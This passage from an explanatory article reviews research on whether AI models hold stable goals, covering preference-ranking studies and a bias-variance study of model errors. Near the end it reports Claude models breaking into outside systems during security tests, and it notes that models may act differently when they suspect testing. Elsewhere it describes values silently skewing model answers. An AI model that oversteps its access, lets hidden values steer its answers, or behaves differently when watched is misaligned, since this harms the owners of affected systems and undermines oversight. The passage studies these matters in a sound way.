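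Other studies have found that such answers are a mixed guide to behavior:

- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to the choices of seven models, and it correctly predicted 94% of choices it hadn't used. But the preferred outcomes failed to work as incentives when the models had something to do.
- *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the setting in which a model was working. Rankings of 50 varied outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a figure that may depend heavily on the setting.
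- *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities and told them that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. It reports that models' values silently influenced their answers.

A consistent ranking is therefore evidence that something in how a model answers is stable, but not yet that the model has a final goal. A model's preferences can have no effect on its conduct when they would be expected to matter, and can also influence it when they should be irrelevant.

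### Consistent and erratic errors

A mind with a stable but unwanted goal should go wrong in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same questions at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

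Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern remained when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. This suggests that hard questions needing more reasoning is not the whole explanation.

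Capability had a mixed effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The length of a model's reasoning predicted incoherence better than its size did. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so they seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

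A model can become more incoherent without causing more accidents. If its total error falls from 20 to 10 and its variance falls from 10 to 7, its incoherence (variance as a share of total error) rises from 50% to 70%, even though its bias also falls, from 10 to 3. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but this is rarely possible when an action can't be undone.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They could measure bias only on tasks with clear right answers, so their conclusion is limited to those tasks. They accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Their results are compatible with the finding that capable models have orderly preferences, because a model can be consistent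 when choosing between A and B, which takes one step, but erratic when repairing software, which takes many.

Real incidents don't always fit either category. When Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic attributed this in a September 2026 assessment to reckless pursuit of their assigned tasks and found no attempt at concealment. Tests are also a weaker guide to a model that suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it thinks the consequences are real, and running more tests may not fix this.
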